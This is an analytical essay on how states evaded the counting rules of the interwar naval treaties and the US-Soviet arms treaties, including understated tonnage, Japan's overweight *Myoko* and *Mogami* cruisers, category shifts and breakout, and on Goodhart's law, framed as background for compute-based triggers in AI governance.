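# How Counting Rules Were Evaded in the Interwar Naval and Cold War Arms Treaties, and What This Implies for Indirect Measures of AI Capability

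## What a counting rule is and how it can be evaded

In the 1930s Germany declared its new battleship *Bismarck* to the British government at 35,000 tons, the most that the naval treaties allowed for a single ship. The finished ship weighed about a fifth more. The British worried about how well such a ship could fight, but nobody can put a figure on that, so the treaties limited weight, which a shipyard can measure.

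The treaties that limited the great powers' battleships from 1922, and those that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons from 1972, contain *counting rules*. A counting rule is a provision that fixes which objects count towards a limit and how much each counts for. One rule might count a ship as 35,000 tons, and another might count a missile as ten warheads. Every such rule uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that nobody can measure directly. Tons stand in for fighting power, and missile silos for the damage a missile force could do. A limit caps what a state may have, whereas a *trigger* is a measured value at which an agreement requires a halt, a review or another restriction. Proposals to pause the training of AI systems once the computation passes a set amount depend on triggers, and therefore on proxies.

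### What both sides can see

A limit is of little use to a state that cannot tell whether its rival is keeping to it. In *The START Proposal*, a Congressional Research Service paper, Lowenthal (1982) distinguished monitoring, which means collecting data on what the other side does, from verification, which means judging what the data show and how to respond. He added that specialists avoid the word "verifiability" because it implies a certainty that nobody can attain, and instead speak of levels of confidence, from high to very low. Monitoring and verification are both easier when the object being limited is large, slow to build and hard to mistake for anything else.

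A state could let foreign inspectors look at the things that matter, but states have seldom agreed to this. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes their reluctance to a trade-off between inspection and secrecy. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promise will often also see other things, such as gaps in its defences, that the inspecting state can exploit in a war or an arms race. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or arming. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

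Their model shows how demanding the first condition can be. A state that cheats pays a cost *k* for a secret attempt to arm. The attempt succeeds in a given period with probability *λ*; if it fails, the other side still detects it with probability *τ*. *S* is what the two sides together stand to lose if the agreement collapses, *W* is what the cheat can expect once it has armed, *V* is what it gets after a collapse, and *δ*, a number below 1, discounts the future. An agreement without inspectors can hold only if

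$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W-V)-k$$

The left side is the reward that the cheat forfeits if the other party finds out, and the right side is its gain from cheating. Suppose, with invented values, that *S* = 10, *W* − *V* = 50, *k* = 1, and *δ* is so close to 1 that it drops out. If a secret attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success per period, the other party must be able to detect a failed attempt at least a third of the time. If that chance is one in five, the required detection rate rises to seven in eight.

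Limits on battleships were relatively easy to monitor. The ships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty judged in 1932 that while spies might miss small violations of the tonnage limits, a "large excess would be readily detected". Limits on armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because a state could quickly call up trained conscripts or switch civil aircraft factories to building bombers. Those limits would have needed inspectors, and the Admiralty did not want them because they might discover that British stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". So the powers limited only their large warships. Coe and Vaynman give a similar account of the Cold War. A proposed freeze on missile forces failed in 1964, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded a few years later, once satellites let each side count the other's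 silos. (Diplomats call a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors its *national technical means*.) Coe and Vaynman concede that internal Soviet records are harder to obtain, so the evidence for the Soviet half of their argument is thinner.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) concludes that states keep the agreements they have negotiated and evade those that others impose on them. It found the interwar naval treaties largely free of violations, although they had no control agency and relied on good faith and, apparently, on naval attachés. The Versailles treaty was violated many times despite its commissions of inspectors. The conclusion is probably partly right, but the comparison is shaky because violations are more likely to be found where there are inspectors. The study also rejected, for lack of evidence, the charge that Germany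 had built oversized capital ships, including *Bismarck*, which did exceed the treaty limit.

### Tons, launchers and warheads

Weight suited the naval treaties because a warship's guns, armour and engines all add to it. Navies call a ship's weight its "displacement" because a floating ship displaces its own weight of water. Bigger guns need heavier turrets and more armour around them. A few extra knots need much more engine power, which means more machinery and a longer hull to protect. A designer held to 35,000 tons who wants more of one thing must give up some of another or save weight in the structure. A weight limit therefore restricts guns, armour and speed together, but lets the designer choose the balance among them. The treaties used *standard displacement*, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water, and they capped the calibre of the guns separately.

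A treaty can count several parts of a nuclear force. The *warhead* is the part that explodes. A long-range *missile* carries one or more warheads. If it carries several that can each go to a different target, they are called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). The missile needs a *launcher*, which can be a silo, a submarine tube or a vehicle. A heavy *bomber* carries bombs or air-launched cruise missiles and, unlike a missile, can return and reload.

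Warheads do the damage but are the hardest to see. Lowenthal wrote that only a physical inspection can show for certain how many warheads a missile in its silo carries, and that SALT I counted launchers partly because of the limits of monitoring. Observers can count warheads without seeing them by watching test flights, noting the largest number that a type of missile has released, and counting every missile of that type as carrying that many. This works because testing is hard to avoid. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, told the Senate in 1979 that a new weapon needs 20 to 30 tests before its owner can rely on it. *Throw-weight*, the whole payload that a missile can deliver, is harder to establish because an observer has to follow the flight from launch to re-entry and work from the missile's radio signals, which its owner can encrypt.

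### Ways round a rule

We can define the forms of evasion using an invented treaty. Two rival states, North and South, each have twenty gunboats of 1,000 tons, with an average of four guns per boat. They agree that each may keep 10,000 tons of warships, that no boat may exceed 1,000 tons, and that vessels under 300 tons do not count. Each fears the other's guns and expects to face about 40 of them after both scrap enough boats to meet the limit.

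*Understatement* means declaring a figure below the true one. South builds ten new boats of 1,250 tons with five guns each and reports each boat as 1,000 tons. The register shows 10,000 tons, while the fleet weighs 12,500 tons and has 50 guns.

*Building to the limit* means designing a weapon to get the most out of a rule without violating its wording. South's boats now weigh exactly 1,000 tons, but its engineers weld the hulls instead of riveting them, shrink the crew's quarters, and use the saved weight for a fifth gun on each boat. South has 50 guns again, and this time every figure it declares is true.

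A *category shift* puts capability into a class of weapon that the rule counts lightly or not at all. South keeps ten ordinary boats with 40 guns in total and adds twenty small boats of 290 tons and one gun each. The rule doesn't count boats that small, so South's counted tonnage stays at 10,000 while its guns rise to 60. Poison gas in the First World War is a real example. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre) recounts that the pre-war ban covered only gas released by projectiles, and that Germany released chlorine from canisters at the Second Battle of Ypres.

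In a *dispute over a definition*, both sides can see the weapons but disagree, possibly in good faith, about what they are. South's coastguard runs five cutters, each of 800 tons with two guns. South calls them police vessels and North calls them warships. Because the drafters never defined "warship", South has either 10,000 tons and 40 guns without the cutters or 14,000 tons and 50 guns with them.

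*Breakout* is rapid growth beyond a limit, using capacity that a state prepared while still observing it. South keeps to the agreed ten boats and 40 guns, but it strengthens the decks to take two more guns per boat and stores twenty guns ashore. When it leaves the treaty, it has 60 guns within weeks, and North, which has prepared nothing, may need years to respond. Lowenthal used "break-out" a little differently, to mean secretly amassing enough extra weapons to upset the balance. He warned that the lower the limit, the fewer extra weapons this takes, which is true of either sense. Twenty extra guns matter a good deal when the limit is 40 but hardly at all when it is 800.

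Understatement breaks a treaty's text, while building to the limit and category shift by definition do not. With a disputed term, the answer depends on who has the better reading. Preparing for breakout is lawful unless the treaty forbids the preparations themselves, as SALT II (the 1979 successor to SALT I) did by banning launchers built for rapid reloading and the stockpiling of surplus missiles beside the silos. Better inspection therefore helps less than one might hope. North could put a perfect scale in every southern dockyard and still catch only the 1,250-ton boats.

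Better drafting can close some of the gaps. Lamberth and Scharre argue that simple rules, especially complete bans, have held up better than rules with exceptions. They acknowledge that the US-Soviet treaties worked despite being complicated, partly because they had only two parties and applied in peacetime.

### Goodhart's law

This pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, he said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone uses it for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart's wording is more careful because it describes only a tendency.

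Two causes can produce the collapse. The first is that the proxy was only loosely tied to the feared quantity from the start. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the simplest version: a measure equals the true quantity plus some noise, so whoever selects on the measure also selects on the noise. Suppose that the four guns per gunboat were only an average, and that of each side's twenty boats five carried three guns, ten carried four and five carried five. If each navy must scrap ten boats, it will scrap those with the fewest guns and keep 45 of its 80 guns. A 50 per cent cut in tonnage then cuts guns by only 44 per cent, even if neither navy designs a new boat or lies about its fleet.

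The other cause is that the parties loosen the tie once the limit is in force. The welded hulls and the 290-ton boats are examples, since South would have had little reason to build either without the treaty. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind "adversarial" because it needs an agent with goals of its own who reacts to the measure. On a strict reading, Goodhart's law covers only this kind. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, says the law excludes spurious regularities and concerns real ones that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A recollection that appears to be Goodhart's own, reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), gives a reason to blame targeting. The oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 disturbed monetary relationships in general, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme in those the authorities had targeted.

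If a proxy is already a poor measure of what the treaty is supposed to limit, negotiators can find this out before signing by checking it against existing weapons. They cannot check in advance for ways the parties will weaken the link later, so the treaty needs some means of revision. The Washington treaty, for example, provided for a conference after eight years to consider what changes new technical developments might require.

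How much harm the loosening does depends on how large the gap between count and capability can become. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a version of this for optimisation in general. In the weak form of the law, pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, and in the strong form it does damage. The outcome depends on the tails of the gap's distribution, meaning how often very large gaps occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that goal and gap are independent and finds that, where both have thin tails, dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect. Applying this to treaties is only an analogy, but a reasonable one. If no 1,000-ton boat can ever carry more than six guns, the tonnage limit will keep restraining South however clever its engineers are. If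 a new weapon could let one such boat do the work of fifty, the limit gives South a reason to look for that weapon, and we should expect it to do so.

The incentives a counting rule creates can also make its count more accurate. Lowenthal noticed that if a treaty counts every missile as carrying the largest number of warheads seen in its tests, the owner has an incentive to load that many, since they count against the limit anyway. The count then matches the real number more closely, but each missile carries more warheads.

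## The standard ton and ships built to the limit, 1921–1930

In the summer of 1921 the US Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the navy secretary, had to choose a measure of naval strength. The American government was calling the other naval powers to a conference in Washington that November and needed a unit to bargain in. The Board knew that bases, merchant ships and shipyards also add to a navy's strength, but it chose battleship tonnage because guns, armour and speed mostly increase with a ship's weight, and because a navy with more battleships usually had more of everything else.

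The American plan would fix future strength in proportion to existing strength, so the ratio depended on how existing strength was measured. For every ten tons of American capital ships (battleships and the faster, more thinly armoured battlecruisers), Japan had 6.8 if one counted every ship in service that was under 20 years old. It had 8.4 if one left out the outdated types that predated HMS *Dreadnought* of 1906. The American delegates also counted unfinished ships, in proportion to the work done on them, and arrived at 5.3. Japan asked for 7, and Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, offered 6. Japan accepted 6 once Britain and the United States agreed to build no new fortified bases in most of the western Pacific.

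### What the Washington treaty limited

The five powers signed in February 1922. The treaty text, in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives each of them one total for capital ships and another for aircraft carriers, in tons of standard displacement:

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
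| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a calibre (bore width) above 16 inches. A carrier could weigh up to 27,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches. Any other new warship could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches. If it exceeded either limit, it was by definition a capital ship and counted towards the capital-ship total. With a few exceptions, the powers also agreed not to start any new capital ships for ten years.

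The treaty set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Hughes had proposed one that would have given the United States and Britain 450,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers. France would have received about 150,000 tons but wanted 330,000. Britain was reluctant too, because it believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on the naval history site Naval Gazing. Small carriers were also exempt, because the treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. Japan later designed the carrier *Ryujo* to use this exemption.

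### A ton without fuel

A warship's weight changes from day to day as it uses fuel, ammunition and food. MaritimeQuest's *HMS Nelson data* lists *Nelson*, the first battleship Britain built under the treaty, at 33,950 tons in the treaty's standard condition and 38,000 tons fully loaded. The negotiators therefore had to pick one condition in which to weigh every ship. They could have chosen full fuel, ammunition and stores, or half or two-thirds of them.

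The Americans objected to any measure that included fuel. Their ships might have to fight across the Pacific, far from a base, while an Italian ship could expect to stay in the Mediterranean. Suppose, with invented figures, that an American cruiser needs 3,000 tons of fuel and an Italian one needs 1,000. If a 10,000-ton limit includes fuel, the American designer has 7,000 tons for the hull, engines, guns and armour, and the Italian has 9,000. If the limit excludes fuel, both have 10,000. The American ship must still use some of that weight for bigger tanks and a hull that can float the extra fuel, but it gives up much less than when fuel counts.

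The treaty therefore defined standard displacement as the weight of a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", including ammunition, food, drinking water and stores, "but without fuel or reserve feed water". Feed water is the fresh water that a ship's boilers turn into steam. Some of it always leaks away, so a ship on a long voyage needs a reserve, and counting that reserve would have penalised long range just as counting fuel would.

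Standard displacement excludes fuel, so it has to be calculated and cannot be observed directly on any ship at sea. It also applied only to new ships. Vessels already complete in 1922 kept the tonnage they had been given under their own navy's rules, so the totals mixed two kinds of ton for as long as the old ships lasted. Hansard (1929), the record of the British parliament, reports a member asking whether the Admiralty would re-measure the old ships, which he thought would considerably reduce their recorded tonnage. The answer was that every type could be re-measured, but that the treaty let existing ships keep their ratings.

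Navies protected ships against torpedoes with bulges, hollow compartments along the hull that absorb part of an explosion. Bulges work better with liquid inside, and because the standard ton excluded fuel, fuel oil in the bulges did not count toward a ship's standard tonnage. The US Navy planned to store oil in the bulges it was fitting to its older battleships.

### Checking a declared weight

The treaty's only check on compliance was the figures each power reported about its own ships. A power that laid down a capital ship or carrier had to tell the others the ship's standard displacement, its waterline length, its greatest beam (width) at or below the waterline, and its mean draught (the average depth of the hull under water) at standard displacement. It had to report the same figures again when it completed the ship. The treaty gave no power the right to visit another's dockyards or weigh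 its ships, and before 1930 the duty to report did not cover cruisers or smaller ships.

Length, beam and draught were worth having because together they nearly determine weight. A floating ship weighs as much as the water it pushes aside, so

$$\text{displacement} = L \times B \times T \times C_B \times 1.025$$

where *L*, *B* and *T* are length, beam and draught in metres, and the result is in metric tons. The block coefficient, *C_B*, is the share of a box of those dimensions that the hull fills, since a hull tapers towards its ends and its bottom. The last number is the weight in metric tons of a cubic metre of seawater.

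*Nelson* is an example. *H.M.S. "Cherrytree"*, a 1925 report by the naval correspondent of the London *Times*, held in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, gives her official length as 702 feet at the waterline and her mean draught as 30 feet at 35,000 tons. Her beam was 106 feet. A box with these dimensions holds about 63,200 cubic metres, or 64,800 metric tons of seawater. The treaty used the British ton of 2,240 pounds, so 35,000 tons are 35,560 metric tons, and *Nelson*'s underwater hull must have filled about 55 per cent of the box.

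Suppose a navy builds a ship with the same length, beam and hull shape that weighs 38,500 tons, a tenth over the limit. By the formula, it will float at 33 feet instead of 30. (The true difference is somewhat smaller, because a hull is fuller near the waterline than lower down, so each added foot of draught supports more weight than the average foot.) Foreign observers can measure length and beam from photographs, so the navy declares those truthfully, but it declares a draught of 30 feet and a weight of 35,000 tons. Because the declared figures all fit the formula, checking them against each other won't reveal the lie.

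Someone who got near the ship could read the draught marks on its hull but would not know how much fuel was on board, and the weight of the fuel could easily account for the difference. *Nelson*'s full load added about 4,000 tons to its standard weight. A true 35,000-ton ship with full tanks would therefore float deeper than the 38,500-ton ship with empty ones.

Estimating tonnage was also difficult because no government had to declare a ship's block coefficient. An analyst who had *Nelson*'s true dimensions but guessed that the hull filled 60 per cent of the box would have put the ship at about 38,300 tons and accused the British of cheating. Governments therefore could not detect small excesses or prove the ones they suspected.

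*Naval Gazing*, replying to a reader, guessed that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent in this way, beyond which the cheating would become more and more obvious. The reply doesn't show how it reached that figure, which looks high for a false draught alone. On *Nelson*'s dimensions, a 30 per cent excess would mean seven to nine feet of undeclared draught. A navy that wanted to hide that much would probably have to understate the beam as well.

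### Arguing from the text

Between 1922 and 1930 the British and American navies also added weight or fighting power to their ships in ways they said did not break the treaty. Some of their legal arguments were much stronger than others.

The best-known case is the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The United States had battlecruisers of more than 43,000 tons under construction, and its naval delegates wanted to finish two as carriers instead of scrapping them. Hughes opposed this at first because he thought it contradicted the spirit of the conference. The delegates argued that removing the big guns and nearly all the armour would bring each ship down to about 33,000 tons. Article IX therefore allowed each power two carriers of up to 33,000 tons, which it could convert from ships due for scrapping.

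A February 1922 plan reproduced by the Naval Historical Center lists the converted ship at 33,000 tons under the treaty definition and 38,830 tons in "normal" displacement, an older measure that included part of the fuel. The design did not stay at 33,000 tons, and Warship Projects' *Washington Cherry Trees I./ Part 3* (2017) records that the limit came to look unreachable and that somebody proposed removing half the machinery.

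The Navy got around the limit by applying the treaty's paragraph on modernisation to the two conversions. This paragraph allowed a power to add up to 3,000 tons of bulges and deck armour to an existing ship, to protect it against submarines and aircraft. Naval Gazing reports that for nearly their whole careers, the Navy listed the two ships at 33,000 tons "with an asterisk", when the true figure was 36,000.

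This argument had some merit. The paragraph mentions carriers as well as capital ships, and the two hulls already existed, half-built, when the powers signed. But the paragraph deals with "retained" ships and lets the powers equip "existing tonnage". *Lexington* was on neither list of ships that the United States could keep. She was permitted only under Article IX, which set a ceiling of 33,000 tons. That ceiling would have meant little if a navy could complete a ship at 36,000 tons by calling part of the weight an improvement. The American reading was probably the weaker one. If so, the Navy was understating each ship by 3,000 tons, although it did put its argument on record with the asterisk.

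Counting the ships below their true weight also affected the national total. *Carrier Evolution IV*, a history of purpose-built carriers, notes that *Lexington* and *Saratoga* used 66,000 tons of the American allowance and left 69,000 for later ships. At their true weight they would have used 72,000 and left 63,000.

The same paragraph on modernisation banned changes to the calibre, number or "general type of mounting" of a ship's main guns, which led to a quarrel. By the early 1920s aircraft could observe where shells fell beyond the view from the ship, so guns that could point higher, and therefore shoot farther, had become much more useful. In January 1923 the US navy secretary told a committee of the House of Representatives that the British had already altered most of their battleships to let their guns point higher. In March, Congress voted $6.5 million to do the same on thirteen American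 ships. The British ambassador protested the next day that no British ship had been altered, and that the American naval attaché in London had known this since January.

A later British note argued that the work would amount to reconstruction, which the treaty forbade. Hughes disagreed, and his argument seems stronger, since a mounting that lets the gun tilt further is arguably still the same general type. But he also told Congress that the change would encourage the competition that the government was trying to reduce. The Navy put it off, and in 1927 American battleship guns still rose to only 15 degrees. (Naval Gazing reverses the roles, with the Americans at first reading the clause as a ban and the British not, but the diplomatic notes of 1923 and 1924 suggest otherwise.) Elevation adds range without adding much weight, so the change would hardly have shown up in a ship's tonnage. The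 treaty also provided no way to examine a rival's turrets, and Congress had voted the money based on a report that the British government called false.

*Nelson* had a layer of compartments inside her hull that the crew could fill with water to absorb the force of a torpedo. Naval Gazing mentions, in a comment, the dodge of keeping such compartments dry most of the time so that the water need not count toward a ship's standard displacement. The comment names no ship or document, so it is thin evidence for what the Admiralty argued, but the argument can still be tested against the treaty's wording.

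The definition includes stores and implements "of every description that are intended to be carried in war", and water that the crew lets in before a battle is carried for exactly that purpose. A British lawyer could have objected that the definition lists drinking water for the crew but not seawater, which a ship can take in or pump out within hours. When the powers defined a submarine's standard displacement in 1930, they expressly excluded "ballast water of any kind", but they added no such words for surface ships. That suggests that they knew how to exempt water when they wanted to, though it could also mean that they thought of such water as separate from the ship.

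## Japan's overweight ships, 1924–1936

At Washington, Japan accepted 60 per cent of the American capital-ship tonnage instead of the 70 it had asked for. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size. The Japanese Navy tried to make this up with cruisers, destroyers and submarines, whose total tonnage the treaty did not limit. Japan could not hope to build more of these than the United States, so the Navy wanted each one to be stronger than its foreign counterpart.

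The powers met again in London in 1930 to limit the smaller warships too. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* records that in November 1929 the Japanese cabinet resolved to demand 70 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers (those with 8-inch, or 203 mm, guns) and in the smaller warships as a whole, and to keep its 78,000 tons of submarines. The United States objected strongly, and the treaty that followed set totals for all these types. A Japanese cruiser's weight, which in the 1920s had only to stay within 10,000 tons, now also counted towards a national total.

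### The *Myoko* class

In July 1922 the Navy proposed four cruisers of 10,000 tons, which became the *Myoko* class. An unsigned, unsourced article on Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, describes how they grew. The Naval General Staff, which set the requirements, first asked for eight 200 mm guns, eight torpedo tubes and a range of 10,000 nautical miles. The designer, Yuzuru Hiraga, persuaded it to accept ten guns, a shorter range and no torpedoes, because he thought torpedoes stored above the engines would endanger the ship. The design the Navy approved in August 1923 had a standard displacement of exactly 10,000 tons, but it displaced 11,850 metric tons in the Navy's trial condition, with about two-thirds of the fuel and other consumables on board.

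The Navy's torpedo specialists then got their tubes back, first eight and later twelve. The Staff raised the number of smaller guns from four to six, and in 1928 the Navy added deckhouses to give the crew more room. The Staff calculated that these changes would add 500 metric tons and bring the trial weight to 12,350. But *Nachi*, the first ship completed, weighed 13,338 on trial.

The Navy had therefore approved about a third of the extra 1,488 metric tons, and the other two-thirds came from ships turning out heavier than planned. According to the article, the Staff knowingly exceeded the treaty limit. That is an inference, but a strong one if the Staff did calculate the 500 tons, because it was adding them to a design that had no spare tonnage. The larger, unplanned excess may have been an honest mistake at first, but not after the Navy weighed *Nachi* and went on calling her a 10,000-ton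 ship.

The article puts *Nachi* at about 11,250 tons standard, apparently by scaling up 10,000 tons in the same proportion as the trial weight. But a heavier hull doesn't increase the weight of fuel a ship carries. The design allowed 1,690 metric tons for the difference between trial and standard weight. Subtracting that from *Nachi*'s trial weight gives about 11,460 long tons, the unit used in the treaty. The encyclopedia article *Myōkō-class cruiser* gives 11,633.

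The extra weight also made the ships worse in some ways. They floated deeper, so less of the armour belt showed above the water. *Weapons and Warfare* puts the difference at almost four feet, which seems too much, because an extra 1,500 metric tons would sink a hull about 200 metres long and 19 wide by only about half a metre. The Navy ran the speed trials at 12,350 metric tons, the weight the ships should have had, and even then only two of the four exceeded the designed 35.5 knots.

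### Six cruisers from one allowance

The four cruisers of the *Takao* class, which followed *Myoko*, used up the tonnage that the London treaty gave Japan for cruisers with 203 mm guns, so the Navy had to drop its plans for an improved *Takao*. The treaty had a separate allowance for cruisers with guns of up to 155 mm, and Japan could still build 50,955 tons of these by the end of 1936. The Naval Staff divided this tonnage among six ships, four of 8,500 tons (the *Mogami* class) and two of 8,450.

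The 8,500-ton figure therefore came from a division calculation, not a design. The Staff wanted fifteen 155 mm guns, twelve torpedo tubes, a speed of 37 knots and protection close to a heavy cruiser's. Navypedia, an online warship reference, says there was no hope of fitting all this into 8,500 tons. It puts the design at 9,500 tons in 1931, even though the designers had saved weight by welding the hull.

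Japan started building *Mogami* in October 1931. The London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, required each power to report a new cruiser's standard displacement within a month of laying the keel. The Navy therefore probably knew when the report was due that the 8,500-ton figure was about 1,000 tons too low. The *Myoko* design, by contrast, had begun within the limit.

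Military Wiki gives the ships' displacement on trials as 11,169 tons but not how much fuel they carried, and two-thirds of a full load would have weighed about 1,500 tons. However, *Mogami* weighed 13,758 tons at full load, and subtracting her 2,300 tons of oil leaves a little over 11,000. So 11,169 tons is probably close to her standard displacement, which would put her about 31 per cent over her declared weight, almost exactly the excess that Naval Gazing guessed a navy could hide.

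The false figure let Japan plan more ships. An allowance of 50,955 tons covers the Staff's six cruisers at their planned weights, but only five ships of 9,500 tons or four of 11,169 tons.

### Guns to be exchanged later

In 1939 and 1940 the Navy replaced the five triple 155 mm turrets on each *Mogami*-class ship with twin 203 mm turrets, which turned four light cruisers into heavy ones. A shell's weight grows roughly with the cube of its calibre, so a 203 mm shell weighs a little more than twice as much as a 155 mm one. Ten of the larger guns therefore fire about 50% more weight per salvo than fifteen of the smaller ones.

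A turret turns on a ring of rollers above a *barbette*, a fixed armoured cylinder that runs down into the ship. Shipyards can exchange turrets without rebuilding the ship only if the new turret fits the old barbette and the hull can carry it. According to Navypedia, the Staff's original requirements for *Mogami* included a quick change to 203 mm turrets. If so, the Navy designed the ships for breakout from the start.

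The exchange of guns proves only that the Navy could make it, and the dates give some reason to doubt that the Navy was ready to make it quickly. *Suzuya* and *Kumano*, the last two ships of the *Mogami* class, were still in the shipyard when the treaty expired at the end of 1936. The Navy completed them in October 1937 with 155 mm guns anyway, and replaced these with 203 mm guns about two years later. If it had kept a stock of 203 mm turrets, those two ships would have been the obvious place to put them. The two 8,450-ton cruisers that became the *Tone* class did get 203 mm guns before they were finished because, as NavWeaps notes, the Navy changed their design during construction. The Navy probably planned the exchange from the start, but there is little sign that it had prepared the turrets.

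### Tenders with room for a flight deck

The Navy also built auxiliary ships that it could convert into aircraft carriers. Some were submarine tenders, which carry supplies and workshops for submarines, and others were seaplane tenders. The London treaty did not count such ships if they met certain conditions, including a designed speed of no more than 20 knots, no more than four guns above 3 inches and no more than three aircraft operated at sea.

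*Submarine Tenders* (1943), a recognition sheet from the US Navy's Division of Naval Intelligence, lists *Taigei*, a Japanese tender of 1934, with a top speed of 20 knots, four 5-inch guns and three aircraft, each the most that the treaty allowed. The sheet also gives her 10,000 tons and a waterline length of 647 feet, about the length of a heavy cruiser. Japan's older submarine tender *Komabashi* was 227 feet long. Her size alone doesn't prove that the Japanese Navy wanted *Taigei* as a carrier, since a tender can use the space, but the Navy later converted her and at least four other tenders into carriers.

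The scheme was a slow way to prepare for breakout. The tender *Takasaki* became the carrier *Zuiho* in 1940. Silverhawk Author's *Japan*, a survey of the country's carriers, dates the conversion of *Taigei* to 1941–42 and that of the seaplane tenders *Chitose* and *Chiyoda* to 1943. MacDonald (1963) counts six large and three lighter Japanese carriers when the Pacific war began, five years after the treaties had expired. Of these, only *Zuiho* was a converted tender.

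### Ships too small to count

Japan used the Washington treaty's exemption for carriers of 10,000 tons or less when it designed the carrier *Ryujo*. According to History of War's *Ryujo (aircraft carrier)*, the Navy planned a ship of 8,000 tons with 24 aircraft. It then decided that 24 aircraft were too few to be useful and put a second hangar on top of the first without enlarging the hull. The ship could then carry 48 aircraft and operate 37 of them.

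Japan still declared *Ryujo* at 8,000 tons, although Navypedia puts her real weight near 10,000. At that weight she was close to the exemption limit but not clearly above it, so Japan may not have needed the false figure to keep her uncounted. The London treaty then changed the rule to count carriers of any size. After that, every ton Japan left off *Ryujo*'s declared weight could go to another carrier.

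Japan used the *Chidori* class from the beginning to shift work from a capped category of ship to an exempt one. The London treaty capped Japan's total destroyer tonnage but exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, in a Japanese collection of engineering accidents called the Failure Knowledge Database, reports that the Navy cancelled a planned class of 1,000-ton destroyers because they would have used too much of the total. It instead ordered the *Chidori* torpedo boats, at under 600 tons each, to do the same work along the Japanese coast.

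The navy wanted each boat to have three 127 mm guns, four torpedo tubes, a speed of 30 knots and a range of 3,000 miles. The designers used light alloys and welding, cut the weight of engines and weapons as far as they could, and planned for 527 tons. But the boats carried the same kind of gun turret as a destroyer, and the armament departments kept asking for more elaborate equipment. When the shipyard weighed *Chidori* after her launch, she was 30 tons too heavy, and her centre of gravity was 30 centimetres too high.

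### The *Tomozuru* capsizes

A high centre of gravity makes a ship easier to roll over. During trials in the autumn of 1933, *Chidori* leaned more than 30 degrees in a fairly gentle turn at 28 knots. The shipyard added bulges to her sides, after which she leaned only 20 degrees in a much sharper turn, and the Navy accepted her. Her sister *Tomozuru* got the same bulges and entered service in February 1934.

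In the early hours of 12 March, *Tomozuru* capsized in a rough sea while returning to Sasebo from a night exercise. Other ships found her still afloat that afternoon and towed her into port, where rescuers got 13 men out alive. A hundred of the crew died. Within three weeks, an inquiry reported that the boat lacked stability, and the Navy reviewed the stability of its whole fleet, including ships under construction.

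A modern calculation complicates that verdict. Kojima (2021), in *A Consideration on the Capsizing Accident of Torpedo Boat Tomozuru*, reconstructed the hull from surviving drawings and applied a test like the one in Japan's ship stability rules. The test compares the energy that wind and waves put into a roll with the energy needed to push the ship past the point where it can recover. With the wind from behind and to one side, as the records describe, *Tomozuru* could absorb 9.7 units of energy and needed to absorb 8.0, so she should have survived. With the wind directly on her side, she could absorb 8.1 and needed 8.6, so she would have failed the test.

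Kojima therefore thinks the boat *broached*, meaning that a wave from behind swung her round until she lay side-on to the sea. When the Navy docked her, it found her rudder turned 32.5 degrees, far more than a straight course needs, which suggests the crew were fighting such a swing. The waves were also almost twice as long as the boat, which was probably long enough to cause one. If she did broach, the decision to return to port in that sea contributed to the loss. But Kojima also reports that her stability index, a measure the Navy used afterwards, was 0.483 when it should have been at least 1.

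This depends on how much the boat was carrying. Kojima assumes roughly her trial condition, in which she could lean about 64 degrees and still come upright. According to the Failure Knowledge Database, she had little fuel and water low in the hull and a full load of torpedoes higher up, and could recover only from angles of less than 50 degrees. If that is right, her margin was smaller than Kojima's figures show, and she may not have needed to broach to capsize. Either way, a boat that met the stability standard would have had a better chance of staying upright.

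### The storm of September 1935

Eighteen months later a typhoon caught the Fourth Fleet during manoeuvres off the north-east coast of Japan. Waves broke the bows off two destroyers, *Hatsuyuki* and *Yugiri*, with 51 men inside them. In *The 4th Fleet incident*, an engineering study for the same accident collection, Kobayashi found that every ship in the storm was damaged. Waves crushed walls around *Ryujo*'s bridge, rivets worked loose in *Myoko*, and existing wrinkles in *Mogami*'s welded bow grew until the main structure began to fail. *Taigei* leaned more than 50 degrees and took in water.

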